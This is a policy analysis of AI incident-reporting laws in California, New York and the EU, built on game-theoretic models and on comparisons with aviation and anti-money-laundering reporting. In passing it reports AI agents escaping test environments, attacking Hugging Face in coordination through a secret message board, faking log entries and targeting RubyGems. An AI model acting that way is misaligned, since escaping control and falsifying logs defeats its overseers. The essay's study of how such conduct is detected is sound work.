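In the game as described, a definition only has to be conspicuous. Finnis quotes the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote that people generally solve such problems by converging on whichever option stands out, even if it is no better than the others. A glossary from a respected body could be enough. But in AI, several definitions stand out. By the end of 2026 a developer could choose among those of the OECD, the EU, California and the US federal agencies. A statute has an advantage because companies' lawyers have to read it.

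The game also gives a mismatch a payoff of zero, but a developer can learn from its own records whatever its rivals do. Suppose instead that each company gets 2.2 when both use their favourite definitions. If both were using the narrow definition, Alder could raise its payoff from 2 to 2.2 by switching back to the broad one. Birch would abandon the broad definition for the same reason. The only stable outcome is then disagreement, with a total payoff of 4.4 instead of 5. An announcement won't change this, but a penalty of more than 0.2 for departing from the shared definition would. Whether a definition has to be binding therefore depends on how much companies lose by using different ones, and nobody seems to have measured that for AI incidents.

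Finnis's deeper objection to games of this kind is that they assume every player prefers any agreement to none. In his river case, many people would rather have no scheme at all. Some developers may likewise prefer no incident reporting scheme, and even those that want a common definition may be tempted to report less than their rivals do. A company that publicly adopts a definition can still apply it leniently in private. So even if a definition could spread by example, the duty to report under it probably needs legal force.

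Agreement is harder when a developer thinks the chosen definition is dangerous, not just second best. Suppose Alder believes that the narrow definition, which counts only injuries, will let a disaster build up unnoticed. Agreeing on it is then worth −1 to Alder, and the other payoffs stay as in the table. Alder will use the broad definition whatever Birch does, because it gets 3 instead of 0 if Birch also uses it, and 0 instead of −1 if Birch doesn't. If Birch knows this, it does best by using the broad definition too. Alder gets its way because it objects so strongly, so every company has a reason to exaggerate how dangerous it finds the definition it dislikes. If the authority chooses the narrow definition anyway, it needs a penalty of more than 1 to make Alder comply.

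As Alexander recalls, he and Schauer conceded that a settlement could be too bad to be worth having. Their test case is the Supreme Court's 1857 *Dred Scott* decision, which held that Black Americans could not be citizens and which Abraham Lincoln refused to treat as binding on everyone. They think that the Court, from its own position, could rightly demand obedience and that Lincoln could still have been right to refuse. That seems correct, but it gives a legislator no way to tell how bad a definition must be before having none would be better.

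Reporting law eases this problem for developers that want to report more than it requires. A duty to report is a minimum, so a developer that thinks a narrow definition is dangerous can file the reports it owes and then volunteer others. But a developer that thinks a broad definition is harmful, perhaps because each report might leak a security weakness, cannot lawfully report less. If officials added the voluntary reports to the total, Alder would look more accident-prone than Birch just for being more open. Officials can prevent this by recording which reports the law required and counting the two kinds separately.

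### How the United States changed its count of runway incursions

Aviation regulators kept two counts for a while when the United States changed its definition of a runway incursion, which is roughly the presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway where it should not be. AINonline (2007) reported that countries had used at least 20 different definitions before the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted a single one in November 2005. Until then, authorities that wanted to compare themselves with others had to find where their data overlapped, as Australia's transport safety bureau did with American figures (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004).

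The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helped write the ICAO definition and hoped that a common one would reveal common causes. It began using the definition on 1 October 2007. The FAA's *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* presents the change as part of a goal of international leadership. ICAO can't fine a country for defining incursions differently, so this is some evidence that a definition can spread just by being prominent. But the FAA had no competitors and faced no penalty for a higher count. American airports with control towers already had to report every incident on their runways and taxiways, and the FAA decided which incidents were incursions. Under the state AI laws, developers make the equivalent decision themselves.

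The FAA had counted an event only if it involved a potential conflict, for example between two aircraft, and had recorded the rest as "surface incidents". The international definition covers anyone or anything wrongly on the runway's protected area, even if nothing else is near. In *Runway Safety* (Krakowski, 2008), a senior FAA official told Congress he expected the count to triple, and gave figures under both definitions. *Aviation Safety* (Dillingham, 2008), testimony given the same day for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also gave figures under both. Their figures put the new count at about 2.4 times the old one.

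| Fiscal year | Incursions, old US definition | Incursions, international definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 370 | 891 |
| 2008, first nine months | 293 | 712 |
| 2008, to mid-September | 388 | 953 |

Measured by the international definition in both years, incursions rose by 13% from 2007 to 2008. Comparing the final 2008 total of 1,009 with the 370 originally published for 2007 would have suggested that they had nearly tripled, because the 2007 figure used the old definition. Incursions also rose under the old definition, by 7% over the first nine months, so the new definition does not explain all of the apparent increase.

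The breakdown of causes changed in a more misleading way. The number of incursions caused by air traffic controllers' errors hardly changed, from about 104 of 370 in 2007 to about 95 of 953 in 2008, but their share fell from 28% to about 10%. Krakowski explained that the new definition had added many errors by pilots and drivers that endangered nobody, which lowered the controllers' share.

The change in definition also made rankings of airports less reliable. Dillingham listed the American airports with the most incursions since 2001, with O'Hare in Chicago first at 66. According to a note to the list, the totals combine seven years under the old definition with most of a year under the new one. An airport where vehicles often strayed onto empty runways could have moved up the list because of its 2008 count alone.

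Two things limited the damage. The FAA had always kept records of surface incidents, so it could estimate earlier years' counts under the new definition: 779 incursions in 2005, 816 in 2006 and 892 in 2007 (elsewhere the same report gives 891). And the change did not affect the two most serious categories, in which a collision was narrowly avoided or a significant possibility. Their combined count remained comparable across the change, falling from 53 in 2001 to 24 in 2007, with 25 in 2008. The FAA also went on applying the old definition for comparison. Without the old count, Dillingham could not have told Congress that the overall rate in 2008, at 6.72 per million tower operations, had passed its 2001 peak of 6.1.

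It is harder to tell whether the common definition made runways safer. The FAA projected that serious incursions would fall by at least half in 2009, but it had also gotten airlines to retrain crews and airports to improve their markings, and it was installing new ground radar. We also cannot tell from American counts whether comparing countries revealed the common causes the FAA had hoped to find.

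This history is useful for AI law because the new definition included everything that counted under the old one, and the FAA graded each event by severity. Anyone with the full records could therefore recover the narrower count. But a state that collects only reports of injuries and widens its definition in 2029 can't recover the broader count for earlier years, because it will have no records of harmless escapes unless developers happen to have kept their own. Sidhu and colleagues list a related open problem, which is how to choose categories that will last as the technology changes, without revising them so often that the years can't be compared. Starting with a broad definition and grading each event avoids part of this problem, though someone has to pay for collecting and reading the additional reports.

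### New York, Illinois and the cost of agreeing

American states have been converging on the narrow definition. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a safety incident differently, using a definition that Sidhu and colleagues describe as tied to a threshold of critical harm. That definition also counted some events that hurt nobody, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A regulator might have argued that it covered the attack on Hugging Face, but the final act replaced it with California's wording.

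New York gained a lower casualty threshold in the exchange, but it also took on California's gaps. The largest is that a runaway agent need not be reported if it injures no one. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Illinois followed, and a bill in Massachusetts uses California's casualty figure.

CSIS attributes the wider convergence in AI rules to the same few companies, researchers and campaign groups advising governments in several places at once, and to state legislators coordinating with each other. It warns that the measures that spread most widely are a minimum common denominator, meaning what everyone involved could accept.

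The three states also share a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. CSIS notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three notable models were above that threshold and about fifteen were between it and the EU's lower one. Developers rarely publish their models' computing figures, so the estimates could be wrong. If they are roughly right, an incident involving one of those fifteen models would fall outside all three states' duties.

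With a shared definition, a developer can train its staff to apply one test in California, New York and Illinois. The saving is limited because the deadlines differ and a cautious company will work to the shortest. The states also gain less from coordinating than countries did in aviation. Each country has its own runways, so a common definition let countries pool information that none of them had alone. The three states will receive reports from the same few companies about the same models, so if a model injures someone, all three will hear about the same injury. Officials can compare developers as long as one state applies a single definition to all of them.

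Different definitions would give the public several chances to hear about an event. Suppose three states each used a definition that missed 40% of the incidents officials ought to know about. If the misses were independent, all three definitions would miss the same incident only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one shared definition.

That calculation overstates the benefit of separate definitions, because legislators who write separately often leave out the same things. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. It found some of California's gaps there too, including no duty to report near misses and no way to combine small related incidents. Only 22% of the provisions it examined were in binding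 law. If New York had kept its own definition, the two states' gaps would probably still have overlapped a good deal, though less than they do now.

A shared definition can also be hard to leave, even when both companies would be better off with another. Suppose that after some bad years the broad definition becomes worth 4 to Alder and 4 to Birch, while the narrow one is still worth 2 and 3. If both are using the narrow definition, neither will switch alone, because whichever company switches first gets 0.

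States can depart from a shared definition more easily, because the companies they regulate operate in all of them. If New York went back to counting harmless escapes, developers would have to report them there whatever California did. They could keep one broad list and pick out the events that California requires, as the FAA did with its old and new counts. California might benefit too, since Gluck notes that New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies. Developers would have much more work if New York's definition covered only some of the events in California's and added others, because their staff would have to apply two separate tests to every event.

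## What a report, or the absence of one, tells outsiders

Alder and Birch could agree on what counts as an incident and still hide their own. Neither would gain by using a different definition from the other, but either could gain by hiding its failures while still reading its rival's reports. If a company files nothing for a year, the public can't tell whether its models stayed within their limits or the company kept quiet when they didn't. A reporting rule provides assurance to the extent that it lets rivals and the public draw conclusions from a report or the lack of one.

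### Candour between rivals

Each company now chooses whether to report its incidents candidly or to keep quiet about any it can hide. Alder's payoff again comes first.

| | Birch is candid | Birch keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is candid** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder keeps quiet** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both are candid, each suffers some embarrassment but learns from the other's failures. If only Birch is candid, Alder learns just as much, avoids the embarrassment and may pick up customers whom Birch's reports have scared off. So when Birch reports, Alder gets 3 by reporting and 4 by keeping quiet. When Birch keeps quiet, Alder gets 0 by reporting and 1 by keeping quiet. Alder does better by keeping quiet either way, and the same is true for Birch, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to be candid won't solve it, because Alder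 does better by breaking its promise even if it fully believes Birch's.

A penalty can solve this problem. Keeping quiet is worth 1 more than candour whatever the rival does (4 − 3, or 1 − 0), so an expected penalty above 1 makes candour the better choice for both companies. With a penalty of 1.5, a company facing a candid rival gets 2.5 by keeping quiet and 3 by reporting. Against a quiet rival, it gets −0.5 by keeping quiet and 0 by reporting. Both companies then report, both get 3, and neither is penalised. A developer could therefore sensibly lobby for such a penalty, as long as it also applied to its rivals.

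The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If keeping quiet about an incident is worth $5 million to a company and the authorities have a 10% chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $50 million to deter silence. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which would be too little even if the state found out every time. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded in September 2025 that amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million. The EU's 3% of worldwide turnover would be enough for the largest developers. The risk of exposure can also deter a company, since it may lose more customers if a newspaper reveals the incident than if it had reported the incident honestly.

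Some developers may be less tempted to exploit a candid rival. If the payoff for doing so is 2.5 instead of 4, mutual candour is stable without any fine. Mutual reticence is also stable, so Alder's choice depends on the probability, q, that it assigns to Birch being candid. Alder expects 3q from candour and 2.5q + (1 − q) from reticence, so candour is better only when q is above two-thirds. In this version, the law might never have to fine anybody if it can make each company fairly confident that the other will be candid.

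Companies also deal with each other every quarter, which could in theory keep them honest without a law. Under the original payoffs, hiding an incident gains Alder 1 now. If Birch catches Alder and stops reporting for good, Alder loses 2 in every later quarter, a loss equivalent to 18 today if Alder values each quarter at 90% of the one before. Birch then needs only a 1 in 18 chance, about 6%, of catching each concealment to make honesty worthwhile for Alder.

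This is a serious argument against needing a penalty but a weaker one against needing a definition. Birch has to show that Alder hid something, and without an agreed definition Alder can reply that the event was never reportable. The retaliation would also hurt the public, which would lose Birch's reports as well as Alder's.

California's rules make it harder for developers to police each other in this way. Developers file through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the state will publish only anonymised totals. Birch would not see whether Alder had filed and would have to trust that the state was checking.

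### What the public can infer from silence

If a developer has a 10% chance of a serious control failure in any quarter (an assumed figure, not an estimate), 100 of every 1,000 quarters will contain a failure on average. If the developer reports 80% of failures, it files in 80 quarters and is silent in the other 920, 20 of which contain an unreported failure. Someone who sees a silent quarter should therefore lower the probability of a failure from 10% to 20 in 920, or about 2.2%. The next table shows the same calculation for lower reporting rates and extends it to a silent year, treating the quarters as independent. Before anyone knows whether the developer has filed, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 34%.

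| Share of serious failures reported | Chance of a failure, given a silent quarter | Chance of at least one, given a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% | 8% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 26% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 33% |

At 5%, which is roughly what a very narrow definition might achieve, a year without reports should leave people nearly as worried as they were before.

The calculation assumes that the developer never files a report in a quarter without a serious failure. If it also filed in 30% of those clean quarters, perhaps to be on the safe side, silence at the 80% rate would still lower the probability of a serious failure to 3.1%. Reports would become much less informative, because a report would raise that probability only to 23% instead of proving that a serious failure had happened. Broad definitions therefore tend to make silence more informative and individual reports less so, unless each report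 also grades the event's severity.

The 5% row is plausible for California. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms in dozens of recent incidents. No publicly known case has clearly met the state's definition. One reason is that the September 2025 amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. This spared companies some paperwork, but it also meant that a company could have several serious incidents in a quarter and comply with the law without reporting any of them.

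### Why suspicion doesn't force companies to disclose

One argument against a reporting law is that companies will disclose incidents voluntarily because silence looks suspicious. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five developers had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 control failures last quarter. Each can prove its own number, and customers know the five numbers but not which developer has which. If all five stay silent, customers assume each had the average, 4. The developers with 0 and 2 can look better by publishing, so they do. The average among the other three is 6, so the developer with 4 publishes. That raises the average to 7, so the developer with 6 publishes too. Only the developer with 8 stays silent, and customers can infer its number.

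The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. In a modified version of the example, each developer is equally likely to have any of the five numbers of failures, but has only an even chance of having counted them. Customers can't distinguish a developer that is hiding a bad count from one that never counted, so they assume about 4.9 failures for any silent developer. Developers that counted 0, 2 or 4 still publish, but those that counted 6 or 8 now look better by saying nothing.

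Control failures are an even harder case, because a developer that had none can't easily prove it. A food company can send its product to a laboratory, but a developer would have to let somebody trustworthy search all its logs, and the search might still miss something. The process never starts if the best companies can't prove that they are the best.

Some sellers stay silent even when the facts are easy to prove. In a 2000 study of salad dressings, Alan Mathios found that before US law required nutrition labels, the low-fat dressings had them and most of the fattier ones did not. Some of the fattiest lost sales when labels became compulsory, so shoppers had apparently not realized that a missing label meant a fattier dressing.

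The record on AI is mixed. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues found that developers had not settled on norms for transparency and that key areas remained systematically opaque, contrary to the argument from suspicion. Some of the disclosures of 2026 fit Dye's version better, because they came after outsiders already knew about the incidents. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, and Google spoke about Gemini's hacks after a newspaper asked. Anthropic's disclosure of the bogus visa applications is an exception, because nobody outside seems to have been asking about them. A company may value a reputation for candour enough to volunteer such incidents, but outsiders can't count on every company to do so, or on any one company to do so every time.

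### What companies have filed

No count of the incident reports California has received appears to be public. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. It will cover incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has "reviewed", according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports. The summary might therefore omit a report that arrived in December and had not yet been reviewed.

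A total of zero reports would be hard to interpret. At the August hearing where Rebecca Bauer-Kahan called compliance with SB 53 unclear, she also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed, according to Mission Local. Her second remark helps explain the first, because if nothing companies do is reportable, both those that obey the law and those that ignore it file no reports.

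Slightly more is known about the EU. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, and alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. The company also hadn't reported its agents' takeover of a German website, though it had reported the Hugging Face attack.

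OpenAI reported one of the three incidents, which is close to the 30% row of the table, but three incidents are a poor sample. The true rate could be lower, because nobody can count the incidents that neither OpenAI nor an outsider has revealed. The rate for serious failures could be higher, since the incident OpenAI reported seems to be the worst of the three. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, and adds that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. Even if OpenAI acted in good faith, that ambiguity leaves outsiders unable to tell whether its silence about RubyGems meant that it had found nothing wrong, thought the event too minor, or hadn't looked.

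The EU's AI Office can at least ask companies for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office's requests about the summer's hacks covered security, external evaluation and how the two companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Act also lets the Commission fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so a company that could have stayed silent must, once asked, tell the truth or risk a fine. But officials have to suspect something before they know what to ask.

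Most other countries have less information to rely on. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (seven at most) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Verification was another common weakness.

### How outsiders could check

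A failure leads to a report only if the definition covers it, the company detects it, and the company files. If those chances are 95%, 60% and 90%, the company reports about 51% of its failures (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9). An outsider who put the probability of a failure in a given quarter at 10% should then lower it to about 5% after a quarter without a report. Because the chances multiply, the share of failures reported can't exceed the smallest of them. If the definition covers only 5% of serious failures, a company that detects every failure and files every required report still reports only 5% of them.

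Detection may be the weakest of the three once a definition is broad. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face after Hugging Face did, and Anthropic took about two months to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police. To measure detection, an outside auditor could plant 20 fake escapes in a company's test records and see how many its staff found. Incidents that outsiders discover also allow an estimate. If researchers independently found ten and the company had already logged six of them, its monitoring would seem to detect about 60% of such events. This estimate is sound only if the company is no more likely to notice the events that researchers find than other events, which is doubtful.

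Logs are useful only if the models can't alter them. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found the secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack, so the log entries they faked could have hidden a great deal. Companies would need to keep records that agents can't write to and compare them with records from outside systems, such as Hugging Face's own timeline of the intrusion, which was valuable partly because OpenAI's agents hadn't written it.

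An audit could test all of this, but SB 53 requires none. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe an approach that relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check what the companies say. But they conclude that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. ARI seems right about the current statute, and the Carnegie report seems right about what the approach needs to work.

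According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2025 version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, though only of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Governor Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These laws help to create a supply of auditors. The recommendations the Governor published in November 2026 would also create demand for them by requiring independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, but they are not yet law.

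A bipartisan federal discussion draft would have licensed auditors look for critical safety incidents at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and would require the companies to report any potential hazard the auditors found, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Auditors with that job would search the logs, which Illinois's auditors will have no clear mandate to do.

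A less burdensome rule would require a statement when there is nothing to report. Large developers in California could add a signed line to their quarterly summaries of internal risk, stating that they had searched their logs in a specified way and found no reportable incident. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith (Mayer Brown, 2025). A signed statement would give careful companies evidence that they had searched and found nothing, and make it harder for careless ones to say that they hadn't looked.

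Employees can reveal what a company's statements leave out, but not failures that nobody noticed. SB 53 protects whistleblowers inside AI companies, but the September 2025 amendments removed contractors from that protection. Contractors hired to review a model's behaviour may be the first to see a failure and have the least security if they report it. Even a small chance that someone will report a failure raises the expected penalty for concealing it, and that chance grows with the number of people who know.

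Outside investigators can find some unreported incidents if they have access. METR and Redwood came at OpenAI's invitation and accepted its limits, so their findings are good evidence about the Hugging Face attack but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI had other incidents to report. The researchers who uncovered the RubyGems incident needed no invitation, because the agents had left traces on a system outside OpenAI. If an agent escapes its restrictions but stays on its developer's servers, it leaves no such traces, and the public depends almost entirely on the developer's monitoring, its staff and any auditor with a right of access to learn of the incident.

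## How penalties, lawsuits and rivalry change what gets reported

A developer that finds a failure in its logs has to decide whether to report it, often without being sure that it legally counts as an incident. Suppose a state has made the federal definition of a control incident binding, and the developer in the freight case asks its lawyers about the forty messages. The lawyers see a 40% chance that a court would call the messages significant. Reporting them will cost the developer money however a court would have ruled, while staying quiet will cost it money only if the state finds out about the messages and shows that they counted.

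### When a company reports a doubtful event

A company that cares only about money will report an incident if the expected fine for silence is greater than c, the cost of reporting. The expected fine is q × p × F, where q is the chance that the incident legally counts as reportable, p is the chance that the authorities find out about it anyway, and F is the fine. The cost of reporting includes some staff time, but most of it probably comes from lawsuits and lost customers.

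Suppose reporting costs a company $5 million and the authorities have a 30% chance of discovering an unreported event. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $300,000, even if the event certainly counts as an incident, and the company never reports. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. The expected fine for hiding an event that certainly counts is then $450 million, so the company reports whenever q, the probability that the event counts, is above about 1.1% (5 ÷ 450).

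| Fine for silence | The company reports if the chance that the event counts is above |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Never reports |
| $15 million | Never reports |
| $33 million | About 50% |
| $167 million | About 10% |
| $1.5 billion | About 1.1% |

A fine of $33 million would not be enough to make the developer report the forty messages, but a fine of $167 million would. With a fine of $1.5 billion, it would also report events that its own lawyers were 98% sure didn't have to be reported.

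The bottom row assumes that a regulator would impose the maximum fine. If the company expects to be fined only 1% of the maximum for a first offence, the fine is $15 million, the expected penalty is at most $4.5 million, and the company again never reports. This may help explain why OpenAI filed no report on the RubyGems incident even though it could face fines on the EU's scale, although it may simply have believed that no report was required.

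Real companies are less calculating than this. Anthropic disclosed its model's bogus visa applications with no obvious fine at stake, and some executives obey the law because it is the law. The inequality is better for predicting which way a rule change will push companies than what any one company will do.

### Avoiding knowledge and choosing labels

Companies withhold incidents when the fine for not reporting is low, and over-report defensively when it is very high. They can also change the facts that go into the calculation.

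The cheapest way for a company to avoid reporting an incident is not to look for it, which is legally safe as long as the deadline runs from discovery. Suppose a search costs $200,000 and would turn up one incident that costs $5 million to report. If the fine for hiding the incident is low, the company can search, fix the fault and say nothing, so searching costs it only $200,000. If the fine is high enough to make it report, searching costs it $5.2 million. A higher fine for hiding known incidents can therefore discourage companies from looking for them. Companies also search because they want their models to work, but a legislature shouldn't rely on that alone. It could start the reporting period when a competent developer would have noticed the incident, or require monitoring directly, as OpenAI asked California to do.

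A company that has noticed a possible incident can also put off "discovering" it by ordering another review. Outsiders can't tell whether the company is being careful or stalling, as with OpenAI's month of silence about the Medicare portal. A short first notice that the company can correct later removes most of the excuse for delay, but it also leads to more reports of events that turn out not to qualify.

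If the federal definition became binding, a developer could also try to avoid reporting an incident by labeling it the work of an outside attacker. The developer would hold nearly all the evidence about what had happened. Suppose the freight model had read a hundred web pages before it sent its messages, and one of them contained a hidden instruction. The developer could blame that page, and few outsiders could show that the model had ignored the instruction.

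A company could likewise describe an event as part of a test, since SB 53 exempts deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The company writes the evaluation's description and might broaden it after seeing what happened. A rule could prevent this by requiring developers to record each evaluation's purpose, with a date, before running it.

Numerical thresholds encourage people to split one large event into smaller ones that don't have to be reported. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and Takáts (2006) notes in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, an economic analysis of money laundering, that launderers respond by breaking large deposits into smaller ones. A developer whose agent damaged many customers' systems could similarly record the damage to each customer as a separate incident below the threshold.

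### What too many reports cost

Suppose an office has enough staff to read 100 reports a year. Under a narrow rule it receives 80, of which 40 are important, and the staff read them all. The legislature then broadens the rule, and the office receives 1,000 reports, of which 60 are important. If the staff read 100 of these at random, they can expect to find six important ones, compared with 40 under the narrow rule, even though companies have reported an additional 20 important events.

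Reading at random is close to the worst way to handle the pile. If a quick sort puts 70% of the 60 important reports among the 100 that the staff read, they find 42, slightly more than the 40 they find under the narrow rule. The sort has to catch two-thirds of the important reports (40 ÷ 60) to match the narrow rule. A broad rule therefore beats a narrow one only if the sorting is fairly good, at least for an office that has to act on reports as they arrive.

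The comparison is a little unfair to the broad rule. The 18 important reports that the staff missed are still on file, and somebody can find them later, whereas the 20 extra events under the narrow rule never reached the office. The office could also hire more people. If a report takes one person a day to read, 1,000 reports need about five full-time readers, which is a small staff for a government that thinks these models might kill people.

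When an office receives more reports than it can read, a developer can hide a report it would rather nobody read among the others. If the office reads a random tenth of what it receives, the developer can file the report, comply with the law and have a 90% chance that no official looks at it soon. The developer could improve its odds by filing a few hundred trivial reports in the same week.

### Banks that report too much

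American banks have faced this problem for decades. They must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money, and they face heavy penalties if they don't. Takáts built the first formal model of how banks respond to these penalties.

In the model, a bank looks into a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. The bank can't convey everything it knows in a short report, so the government must decide how hard to investigate knowing little more than whether the bank filed one. The government fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transaction the bank didn't report, but never for a false alarm. If the fine is large enough, the bank will report every transaction, which helps the government no more than reporting none.

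The fine must therefore be high enough to make the bank investigate, but low enough that the bank doesn't report transactions that look innocent. Takáts gives a formula for each limit, and the following example applies both to an AI developer, using invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of the odd events in the developer's logs are reportable, that investigating one costs $1 million, and that an investigation classifies an event correctly 90% of the time. As before, a report costs $5 million and the authorities have a 30% chance of finding an unreported incident.

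The lower limit is the smallest fine that makes investigating worthwhile. An investigation will indicate that the event is reportable 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), so investigating costs $1.9 million on average, including the cost of reporting. It saves the developer from a fine only if the event is reportable, the investigation shows this, and the authorities would otherwise have found out. The probability of all three is 2.7% (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3), so the fine must be at least $1.9 million ÷ 0.027, or about $70 million.

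The upper limit comes from an event that the investigation suggests is not reportable, but that still has about a 1.2% chance of being reportable. The developer will report it anyway if 0.012 × 0.3 × F exceeds $5 million, which happens when the fine F is above about $1.37 billion.

On these numbers, any fine between $70 million and $1.37 billion works. California's maximum is far too low, and the EU's is slightly too high for the company with a $50 billion turnover. If the investigation is right only 60% of the time, the range shrinks to roughly $172–242 million. At 55% the two limits meet at $200 million, and below 55% no fine works. A vague definition narrows the range in this way because the developer can't tell whether the event counts, even after a thorough investigation. Clear wording keeps the range wide, so the exact size of the fine matters less.

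Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder and banks will already have more to fear. He reasons that banks are honest informants, not criminals. This applies less well to AI developers, who report on their own products. Developers who expect to have to report their failures have an extra reason to prevent them.

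His evidence comes from the United States in the years around the September 11 attacks. Fines from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered barely changed. In 2005, FinCEN complained that institutions were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

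This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it. The attacks both frightened banks and changed investigators' priorities, so prosecutions for ordinary laundering might have fallen even if every report had been excellent. Takáts also counted only cases where laundering was the most serious offence, which leaves out reports that helped convict someone of a more serious crime.

More recent figures make the large volume of reports look less harmful. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and more than $1.3 billion in penalties. Investigators use the reports. That year, 11.7% of the investigations opened by the tax authority's criminal division began with a filing from a financial institution, usually a suspicious activity report. The FBI could link such filings or routine cash reports to 47.6%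 of active investigations in its organised crime and drugs programme, and to 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

These figures probably overstate the system's usefulness, since FinCEN is describing its own work and a link doesn't show that a report helped. About 20,000 of the 4.8 million reports, or 0.4%, concerned subjects of the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists. But the FBI is only one of 464 agencies with access, and the archive can be useful even if nobody reads the other reports, because an investigator who already has a name can search for it. Government users ran more than 63.9 million searches in the year.

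After a serious incident, AI officials could likewise search an archive for every earlier report about the same model or fault. But they will get early warning from it only if somebody reads the reports as they arrive. Too many reports therefore harm early warning more than they harm later investigation.

Evidence from Italy also counts against the simplest version of the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to estimate how inspections changed what banks filed. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can ask about bad reports as well as missing ones, which may be why inspections work better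 than fines that punish only a failure to report.

Governments have tried to reduce useless filing. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) reports that the United States and Europe had recently moved from fixed rules towards a risk-based approach, partly for this reason. In a FinCEN press release (2025), the US Treasury said it wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity". In July 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). That would lower the expected fine for one honest mistake but leave it high for a bank that repeatedly fails to report.

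AI regulators could copy this policy, but probably not the one on documentation. Guidance from the NCUA (2025), which supervises American credit unions, confirms that an institution need not document a decision not to file a report. That saves a lot of work for institutions that review huge numbers of transactions. A frontier developer makes far fewer such decisions, and a short written reason for each would give an auditor one of the few ways to check what the developer withheld.

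### Drug trials

Fear of failing to report has also affected reports from drug trials. A company testing a drug must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days about a serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or within seven days if the patient died. From 2006 to 2014, the FDA's office for cancer and blood diseases alone received an average of 17,686 of these expedited reports a year. In 2010 the agency clarified its definitions to try to reduce the number of useless reports. FDA officials later checked whether this had worked.

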